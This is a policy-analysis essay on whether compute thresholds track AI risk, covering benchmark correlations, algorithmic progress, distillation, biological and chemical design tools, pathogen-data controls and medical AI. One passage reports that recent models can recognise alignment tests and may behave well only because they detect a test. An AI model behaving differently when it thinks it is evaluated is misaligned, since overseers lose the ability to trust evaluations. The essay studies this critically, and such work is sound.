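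The result for bias depends heavily on how the test is built. BBQ has two versions of its questions. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a model shows bias by guessing according to a stereotype. In the other version, the text gives the answer, so the question largely tests reading. Scores on this second version have a correlation of 0.77 with general capability, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting them as a measure of safety. A regulator who relied on those scores would conclude that bigger models are less biased, which the results on the ambiguous questions don't support.

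#### Reliability

A reliable system should also signal when it is likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Whether calibration improves as models become more accurate depends on how it is measured. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and a common measure called the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error alone.

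The difference comes from what the Brier score contains. Let c be a model's stated confidence in its answers and p the share of them that are right. For answers given with the same confidence, the average squared error is:

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The left-hand term is the calibration error, and the right-hand term shrinks as p approaches 1. If one model reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another reports 60% and is right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), so the more accurate model looks better calibrated by this measure.

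This matters in a hospital or bank where staff check only cases where the software reports low confidence. A larger model may make fewer mistakes but be no better at flagging them. Tuning can also make the reported confidence less reliable, since calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models than in the base models.

#### Small specialists and newer models

The correlations compare general-purpose language models with each other, so they don't apply to comparisons between a general model and a specialist one. Gupta and colleagues give an example from image segmentation, in which a program marks the part of a picture that contains a particular object. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100 on a standard test, while PaliGemma, a more general model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. Segmentation has civilian uses, such as assessing damaged buildings,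 and military ones, such as choosing targets. UniLSeg would be the better tool for either.

However, Gupta and colleagues compare models by parameters, not compute. In Ren and colleagues' list, Llama 3 8B also has a higher capability score than the much larger Falcon 40B. But Llama's developer trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with one trillion for Falcon, and so used three times as much compute.

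The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and some of these tests have since become harder to interpret. In a November 2026 note published by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a scenario looks fake or a temptation looks planted. A larger model that behaves well in something like the MACHIAVELLI games may be safer, or it may only be better at recognising a test. A correlation between compute and good behaviour would therefore be hard to trust, even with hundreds of models.

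### The falling compute cost of a capability

The correlations also describe models from a fairly short period. Over longer periods, developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, a term that usually covers better data as well as better designs.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better models separately. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a language model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a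 factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

These training runs are small, only a few times larger than the one for the scan classifier described earlier, and the rate may differ at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because they have less room for useless material. Improvements in design often help large models more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves at most a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but three-quarters of it at 10^25. A company training a small model may therefore gain little from some of the methods that save compute at the frontier.

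#### A worked example

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes:

C = 10^25 / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that now takes 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, would take 10^25 / 81, or about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, after four years. A developer training a model just above the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models could then reach that capability.

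If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 1.9 a year, the rate that follows from Patel and Han's measurements, it will be about 8 × 10^23 after four years and will take seven years instead of four to reach 10^23. This rate comes from a direct experiment, but it is probably too low for finished products because Patel and Han measured only pretraining. It is also an average that ends in 2025. If the requirement fell fivefold a year, which is a guess, it would be 1.6 × 10^22 after four years and would drop below 10^23 in under three years.

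After four years, the compute needed differs by a factor of about 50 between the slowest and fastest of these cases, so uncertainty about the rate matters a great deal to anyone who writes a compute threshold into law.

#### Has progress sped up?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), and the data suggest that the old rates may be out of date. Perplexity is a way of expressing this loss, and a model with lower perplexity predicts text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as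 fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by roughly 2% a year and is now falling by 14%.

There are several reasons not to use a sevenfold speed-up directly in the worked example. The analysis plots loss against release date, not compute, so the faster fall in loss could come from larger training runs, better methods or both. The steep part of the line also covers less than a year. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catch-up and won't continue at the same pace.

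Measurement may also partly explain the slow stretch before 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, which could hide real progress and make the later fall look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

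Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety limits. Perplexity has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects better methods even when they leave the operation count unchanged. But companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different tokenizers and data. Comparisons between sectors would be even harder, because a protein model's error in predicting amino acids and a language model's error in predicting code are not on a common scale, and a credit score has no perplexity.

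### Gains after pretraining

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what developers do to a model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scale appears to be that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on that index, so a difference of 22 is large.

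The same thing seems to have happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He thinks nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast capability improves without better pretraining in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress would have continued even if pretraining had not improved. The result held whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code,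 web pages or mixed training text. But it comes from open models in a period when nobody was capping pretraining, and Ivanov is unsure that it applies to the leading closed models.

These gains weaken the link between compute and capability, though the compute used to achieve them may still count toward legal thresholds. The EU and California both include reinforcement learning in the total, so a developer that uses a lot of compute on it moves closer to the threshold. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add a different amount of capability from one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ widely in capability if their developers divided it differently. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training can improve capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, but their estimate predates most of this work.

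Money and hardware help decide how companies divide compute between pretraining, post-training and inference (running a finished model). Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes this three-way trade-off in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Companies lacked the chips to expand pretraining while also running their products and experiments, and for a time they put those other uses first.

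#### More computation at the time of use

Training compute totals exclude inference compute, which users can increase to get considerably more capability from a model. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 7 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much. A million answers with that much reasoning take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, around a thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3 70B.

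Repeated attempts are another way to spend it. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If its attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 44. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true gain is smaller. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can run an exploit and see whether it gives access. A hospital can't pick the correct result from 44 runs of a sepsis score, because nobody knows which is correct until the patient recovers or falls ill. Extra compute at the time of use may therefore increase some kinds of misuse more than it reduces everyday error.

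Researchers have trouble separating how much inference and training each contribute to capabilities. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other. One of its four measures, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The gains may therefore be smaller for products that run under tight limits.

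The cost of using a given level of capability is also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. This drop reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms, so it can't replace the threefold rate in the worked example. It is more relevant to someone who wants to use a capability without training a model.

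#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In a hypothetical case, a company takes an open model with 8 billion parameters and trains it further on 100 billion tokens generated by a teacher with 400 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^11, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the student on it takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. If the teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the EU's rules allow the company to leave out of its total. Even if a regulator adds the student's original training on 15 trillion tokens, the total is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the teacher's training compute.

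The arithmetic gives how much compute distillation takes but not how much ability the student gains, which depends on the task and on what the teacher's text covers. A specialist product, such as a model that summarises radiology reports, needs only a narrow part of the teacher's ability, so there is less to transfer than for a general assistant.

### The lag between frontier and small models

Distillation, better methods and post-training all help narrow the gap between frontier models and small ones, and Epoch AI has measured their combined effect. According to Epoch AI, a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which it prices at under $2,500, can run models that match the best language models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its earlier estimate of the lag for open-weight models of any size was 5 to 22 months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best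 closed models by four months on average.

The real lag for the gaming card may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, in which case the scores overstate what the models can do on other tasks.

A model small enough to run on a gaming card can still take a lot of compute to train. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on the card when compressed, but training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is far more compute than a hobbyist could get, though below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The lag therefore shows how soon ordinary people can use a frontier capability, but not how soon they could train a model that has it.

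It also suggests that algorithmic progress in pretraining only partly explains how the smaller model caught up. If last year's best model took 10^26 FLOP, the smaller one would match it with about a twenty-eighth of the compute. If pretraining efficiency improves threefold each year, that saving would take about three years. Distillation, post-training and tuning to the benchmarks could explain the rest, though tuning to the benchmarks would not make the model more dangerous.

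For misuse, a lag of about a year is short compared with the life of a statute, so a capability that first appears in a model above the threshold will probably reach models below it before lawmakers revise the threshold. The threshold can still give regulators early warning of what smaller models will soon be able to do, if someone tests the large model for that capability and acts on the result.

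### Benchmarks and harm in use

A benchmark can mislead even about a model's usefulness. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capability index. Much office work involves dealing with unclear instructions, missing information and other people's habits, which test questions usually leave out.

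Benchmarks measure harm even less directly. In the formula H = N × (m × d + e × s), they can help estimate d, the damage a malicious user could do with a model, and e, how often the model makes harmful mistakes. They don't measure N, the number of uses, m, the share of uses that are malicious, or s, the damage from each mistake. A correlation of −0.91 between compute and safety on a weapons quiz therefore concerns only one component of d. To estimate expected harm from it, a regulator would also need to know who has access to the model, what safeguards surround it, and how much of the difficulty in building a weapon comes from a lack of knowledge.

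The gap is wider for sector-specific systems. Discrim-Eval tests chat models on hypothetical decisions about loans, scholarships and organ transplants, and compares their answers for people of different age, sex and race. That test can't be run on a bank's regression model. Whether the model's results are fair to applicants depends on the bank's past customers, the variables its staff included and the cut-off they chose, and the only way to check is to examine the loans.

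## Biological and chemical models in experiments and inventories

Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design biological material. In theory, a compute threshold suits them better than it suits most sector-specific systems. The main worry about a protein design model is that someone could use it to make a more dangerous pathogen or toxin, and extra compute could increase that risk by making the model more capable. A credit model, by contrast, does harm through its mistakes. Biology is also the only field for which a government has set a separate compute threshold.

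### The American threshold for biological models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, and the section that set them contains no explanation for either number (Federal Register, 2023).

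The concern behind the lower threshold, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains, is that people could exploit biological design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to get dangerous material past screening. The order also commissioned a study of the security risks of training AI on biological data, especially data about pathogens.

The choice of 10^23 probably followed the same logic as the choice of 10^26. Heim and Koessler point out that the general threshold was probably above every existing model, so it would apply only to the next generation. The biological threshold was just above nearly all the biological models of the time. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covered nearly a hundred of them and found one above the threshold. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it.

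The model above the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model, which learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained its 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, so the 6PD rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. They finished training in June 2023, four months before the order. The American duty may therefore never have applied to the one model known to exceed the limit when the threshold was set.

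Larger biological models followed. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, training a model of that size passes 10^23 FLOP after about 420 billion tokens. BloombergGPT's developers trained a slightly larger model on more tokens than that.

#### Models outside the threshold

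Many useful biological tools take far less compute to train. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that training RoseTTAFold, a popular program that predicts protein shapes, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The model has 130 million parameters, and its developers trained it for four weeks on eight Nvidia V100 chips, which would have cost about $10,000 to rent in 2023. Moulange and colleagues put it three orders of magnitude below the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but the threshold is only about 270 times higher. At the same prices, reaching it would have cost about $2.7 million. A threshold low enough to include RoseTTAFold would also cover models that any laboratory with $10,000 could train.

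The word "primarily" also excluded models with less than half biological data, a gap that Hooker pointed out. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model that took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its training data included large protein and gene databases but was mostly text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens, which could include every known protein sequence. Such a model would have been below the general threshold of 10^26, and the biological threshold would not have applied because most of the training data would not have been biological.

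Chemical models had no lower threshold. A program that designs small drug molecules usually learns from chemical structures and measurements, not biological sequences, so only the general threshold of 10^26 could apply to it. Yet small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's current database of biological AI.

#### The end of the reporting duty

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, developers would have reported every quarter on models above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters would have reported too. The proposal did not include the biological threshold. A footnote in Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* says the department would deal with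 models covered by that threshold in "a separate survey".

Public comments closed in October 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order the proposal was based on. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) looked for a replacement in 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents. They found no enforceable duty that begins when an AI model produces a protein design. The closest American rules apply later, when someone orders synthetic DNA or starts research on a listed pathogen. The team did the review at a hackathon without an independent legal check, so it is rough, but it agrees with the legal texts described earlier, which now contain no compute threshold specific to biology.

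### How compute and data affect capability

A biological threshold is useful only if the models above it are more dangerous than those below. Some evidence suggests that scale improves performance. Epoch AI reports that protein language models have benefited greatly from more parameters and compute, and that xTrimoPGLM-100B, which used several times more compute than Meta's ESM2-15B, outperforms it on most benchmark tasks. But the two models also differ in developer, data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compute. Most of the benchmarks also concern ordinary protein science, and a model could improve on them without getting better at anything dangerous.

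By 2026, Epoch AI had become more doubtful about scale. It now thinks that the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities that make misuse possible. This is a judgement about the field as a whole, and no controlled experiment has yet tested it directly.

Epoch AI's first survey found that training compute for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. Villalobos and Atanasov updated the data in 2025 and found that most of this growth came between 2017 and 2021 and that it then slowed. If the largest run had kept growing eightfold a year from xTrimoPGLM-100B's 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2023, it would have reached about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The highest figure for these models in Epoch AI's 2026 database is about 10^24 FLOP.

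Developers might have stopped scaling because it no longer helped much, or because they couldn't afford it. Universities build most of the models in the database, and few have budgets for training runs of that size. Epoch AI also knows little about what biotechnology and drug companies train privately. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about the value of compute, but it shows that a threshold based on the earlier trend would have been far too high.

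#### Training without viral data

Experiments that leave out part of the training data reveal more about where a particular ability comes from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The developers of ESM3 trained a version without viral proteins, and it did noticeably worse on benchmarks about viruses. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes plants, animals and people), and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Later training can restore some of the lost ability, so leaving out data is not a permanent safeguard.

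These changes would barely affect training compute. In UniProtKB, a protein database that many developers use, about 2% of the entries are viral. A developer who dropped them would reduce training compute by roughly 2%, or not at all if other sequences replaced them. Two models could therefore have the same design and nearly the same compute but differ sharply in what they can do with viruses. A compute threshold would apply equally to both, and to a model trained with similar compute entirely on proteins from soil bacteria.

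The experiments don't show that compute is irrelevant. They varied the training data but made little change to scale, so among models trained on viral sequences, the larger ones could be more capable. They also measured performance on prediction benchmarks, which is quite different from the ability to design a working pathogen.

Laboratory evidence on that last step is limited, partly because the most direct experiments would be dangerous or illegal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a biological foundation model (one that can be adapted to many tasks in biology) that generated the genome of a significantly modified virus. The virus infects bacteria, not people. The report also notes that AI-generated designs often fail and that researchers must test many to find one that works. Much of the risk therefore depends on laboratory skill and equipment, which training compute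 does not measure.

### What the inventories record

Experiments cover a handful of models. Inventories cover hundreds, and they could in principle show whether the riskiest biological models are also the largest.

#### Epoch AI's database

The 2026 version of Epoch AI's database adds 1,196 models released since September 2024. Researchers found about 34,000 candidate papers in academic databases and used language models to select the relevant ones and extract the details. They checked 72 notable models and every report of a safeguard by hand.

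Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, such as filtered training data, restricted access or a filter on the model's answers. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, which Epoch AI included because people also use them for biology. Among the frontier models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the specialised models, which implies about 17 of some 1,170. Only 2.3% of all models had a reported evaluation of risky capabilities, and most of these were also frontier language models.

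In this database, developers of the models trained with the most compute are the most likely to have taken precautions. A regulator who started with the largest models would mostly deal with companies that already test for biological risks. But the lack of safeguards is a poor measure of danger, because a model that predicts how well an industrial enzyme works may not need any. The database also includes no assessment of whether the safeguards are effective.

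Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small subset of the models, and its estimates ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Biological models vary so much in design that no equivalent of the 6PD rule works for most of them. Of the models, 253 are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, most often Meta's ESM-2, so it is again unclear whether to count the original training run. Before regulators could enforce a threshold in this field, they would have to collect basic figures that many developers don't publish.

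#### The RAND and CLTR index

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, tried to measure risk more directly. Their Global Risk Index rates AI tools by how much they could help someone cause biological harm. The researchers identified 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties, and chose 57 advanced ones to assess (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*).

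RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scores 57 tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities and on their maturity and availability, then combines the results. It rates 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning that they need a case-by-case assessment. The researchers recommended no immediate action for the other 29. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

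The 13 Red tools make up 23% of those assessed, but this is not an estimate for biological AI tools in general, because the researchers deliberately chose advanced ones. Eight of the 13 were fully open source, based on percentages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so anyone can obtain them and their developers can't withdraw them.

The framework's criteria did not include compute. Zakaria lists modest computing needs among the reasons biological tools are hard to control, because such needs make it cheap for new developers to enter the field and make restrictions on chips less effective. In this framework, low compute is therefore, if anything, a source of risk.

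Outsiders can't compare the ratings with compute either, because the index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a precaution against guiding people to the most dangerous ones. RAND or CLTR could make the comparison privately if they had compute figures for every tool, but 57 tools would give only a rough answer. For example, if they found a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.52.

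The result would also be hard to interpret, because the combined score includes availability as well as capability. More compute might make a tool more capable, but models trained with more compute are more likely to come from companies that restrict access. The two effects could cancel out, so a correlation near zero would provide little information about either. Comparing compute with the capability scores alone, separately for each of the eight categories, would be more useful.

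RAND is building a successor to the index, the Risk Index Observatory, which will assess new tools as they appear. It will include a calculator that estimates a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developer enters. If those characteristics included training compute, the observatory could eventually provide the data that the index lacks.

### The toxic-molecule study

The standard example of a hazardous system that needs little compute is drug-design software that Urbina and co-authors repurposed in 2022. Such software normally proposes new molecules and avoids those it predicts to be toxic, but the researchers made it search for toxic ones. Moulange and colleagues report that the system, which combined a molecule generator with a toxicity predictor, rediscovered known nerve agents and suggested new compounds that it predicted to be equally toxic.

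The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the modifications as trivial. They barely changed the software's training compute, but the original version was a tool for making drugs safer and the modified version was for finding poisons. No compute threshold could separate the two, and ordinary drug-discovery software is far below every threshold now in force.

The study's compounds existed only as computer predictions, although it is often cited as if it had produced weapons. Nobody made the compounds or measured their toxicity, and a toxicity predictor can be wrong, particularly about molecules unlike those it was trained on. The researchers also didn't examine whether someone could obtain the ingredients, produce a compound safely or use it in an attack. In the formula for expected harm, the study is relevant to d, the damage that a malicious user could do, but it doesn't show how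 many people would try or how far they would get.

The study also didn't measure how much the software added to what a skilled chemist already knows. The software's rediscovery of nerve agents suggests that the method works, but chemists already knew about those agents. Because the study demonstrated one system and didn't compare models of different sizes, it can't show whether chemical hazards grow with compute. It does show that low training compute doesn't guarantee safety, so a rule that treats every system below a threshold as harmless is mistaken.

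### Alternatives to a compute threshold

If data and purpose matter more than compute in biology, a regulator could base duties on them directly. Researchers and policy organisations have proposed several ways to do this, each covering a different set of systems.

#### Controls on pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling a narrow class of data before developers can train on it. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

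| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this is the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
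| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form |

Restrictions would become stricter at each level. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their own programs and can take out only results that have been checked. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but seldom for large AI training runs. The rules would apply to newly created data and would exempt data on pathogens causing a current outbreak, because public health agencies need to share it quickly.

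Restricting certain training data follows from the experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2, and it would not affect most biologists. Of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's database with known training data, 38 (under 4%) used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Most of the others would probably have no reason to use the restricted data. A data rule can also apply to small models as easily as large ones. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such a rule would also make open release safer, because developers would have less reason to worry about what others might do with their models.

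The main uncertainty is whether dangerous abilities depend on such specific data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important, because a virus's behaviour is hard to work out from its genome alone. But they acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements. If models can learn enough from large amounts of ordinary sequence data, the levels would need revision, and the amount of compute might matter more again. The proposal also can't withdraw data people have already downloaded. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses and ask for more experiments in which developers include or exclude particular datasets.

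#### ESM3 as a systemic-risk model

Another approach would apply existing EU law, on the argument that ESM3 should count as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its training used only about a ninth of the 10^25 FLOP that creates a presumption of such risk, but the Commission can designate general-purpose models below that level, so compute alone doesn't rule ESM3 out.

The argument has some support in the Act. Heim and Koessler note that the criteria for designation include the quality of the training data, the model's capabilities, its number of users and the type of its inputs and outputs. The annex listing these criteria gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats biological foundation models as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt them to many scientific tasks.

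But ESM3 fails the indicative test for general-purpose models in the Commission's guidelines. The Act also defines the relevant capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 might meet this standard if the comparison covered only protein design, but it would fall far short if it covered everything a frontier model can do. The case for designation therefore depends on reading both "general-purpose" and "most advanced" within a single field, which the Commission has not done in its guidelines.

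Designation would help because the developer would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and few developers of biological models now report doing either. But it would apply to very few models. ESM3 is one of the largest in its field, and the developer of its open version already removed some viral and other pathogen sequences from the training data. A small tool for a single task, such as predicting how a virus might mutate, could not plausibly be called general-purpose, so the rules would not cover it however dangerous it was.

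#### Triggers based on function

A regulator could instead ask what a tool does. American policy on risky biological research lists "experiments of concern", such as those that change which species a pathogen can infect, regardless of the equipment used. Moulange and colleagues suggest that a similar definition could identify biological design tools of concern. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on the tool's risk level and whether the user has a legitimate purpose.

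It is difficult to decide which functions are dangerous enough to regulate. Moulange and colleagues found no agreement on this in 2023, and the same prediction can serve both vaccine research and weapons development. A tool's functions can also change after release. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures, but researchers later adapted it to predict which changes in human proteins disrupt their function. A regulator would have to reassess a tool when someone found a new use for it, even though its original training compute would stay the same.

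In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues favour reviews of published research and consultations with experts over direct tests of each model. These cost less and don't require anyone to demonstrate a dangerous ability to prove it exists. However, they depend on what developers publish, so they would tend to miss tools that a company keeps to itself. The RAND and CLTR index shows that such a review is feasible for 57 tools, but a regulator would need a quicker method to sort through more than a thousand.

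The table applies three of the triggers to the same systems. The virus model is hypothetical.

| System | Threshold of 10^23 for biological sequences | Controls on new pathogen data | Trigger based on function |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Well below | Apply only if the developer wants restricted data | Depends on whether structure prediction is on the list |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Above | Apply only if the developer wants restricted data | Depends on the tasks for which people adapt it |
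| Small model that predicts how a human virus will mutate | Probably below | Apply if it needs new data from the higher levels | Probably covered |
| Urbina and co-authors' system | Outside, because it doesn't use biological sequences | Outside, because they cover only pathogens | Covered if the list includes chemistry |

A model's function is closest to the harm that regulators want to prevent, but assessing it requires the most judgement. Data controls are narrower and easier to apply early, provided that the results of the experiments on viral data also apply to other models. Some proposals combine the two. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that recommends protecting biological tools and datasets and restricting the materials needed for a weapon.

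Compute may still have an indirect role, because people increasingly use large and small models together. General-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological software, which lets users give instructions in ordinary language. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group, warns that the combination may have abilities that testing each part separately would miss. There is little research on how much this raises the overall risk, particularly for users without training in biology. The agent may well be above a compute threshold even when the biological tool is far below it. A regulator could therefore learn something about small models by requiring the agent's developer to test it with such tools attached.

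## Medical AI in use and what its failures show

Researchers can't safely test most of the harms people fear from biological models. Medical software is easier to study, because hospitals have used it for years and researchers can compare its predictions with what happened to patients. Some of its best-documented failures come from systems trained with very little compute.

The table below gives rough estimates of training compute for several medical scores, scan readers and language models. Developers have published few of the inputs, so the numbers of predictors, passes and trees are assumptions, as is the design of the care-management score.

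| System | Rough training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Care-management score | 6 × 10^11 | Regression on 1,000 variables from a million patients' insurance claims, 100 passes |
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | 2 × 10^12 | Regression on 100 predictors, 405,000 hospital visits with 100 readings each, 100 passes |
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | 2 × 10^13 | The same data, 500 decision trees with six levels each |
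| Typical AI device for reading scans | 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 | The scan classifier described earlier, without and with general training on photographs |
| Qwen2.5 7B, a language model | 8 × 10^23 | Rule of thumb, 18 trillion tokens |
| Qwen2.5 72B, a larger version | 8 × 10^24 | Rule of thumb, 18 trillion tokens |

Each of the three scores took less than a ten-millionth of the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold, even if the compute estimates are a hundred times too low.

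### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

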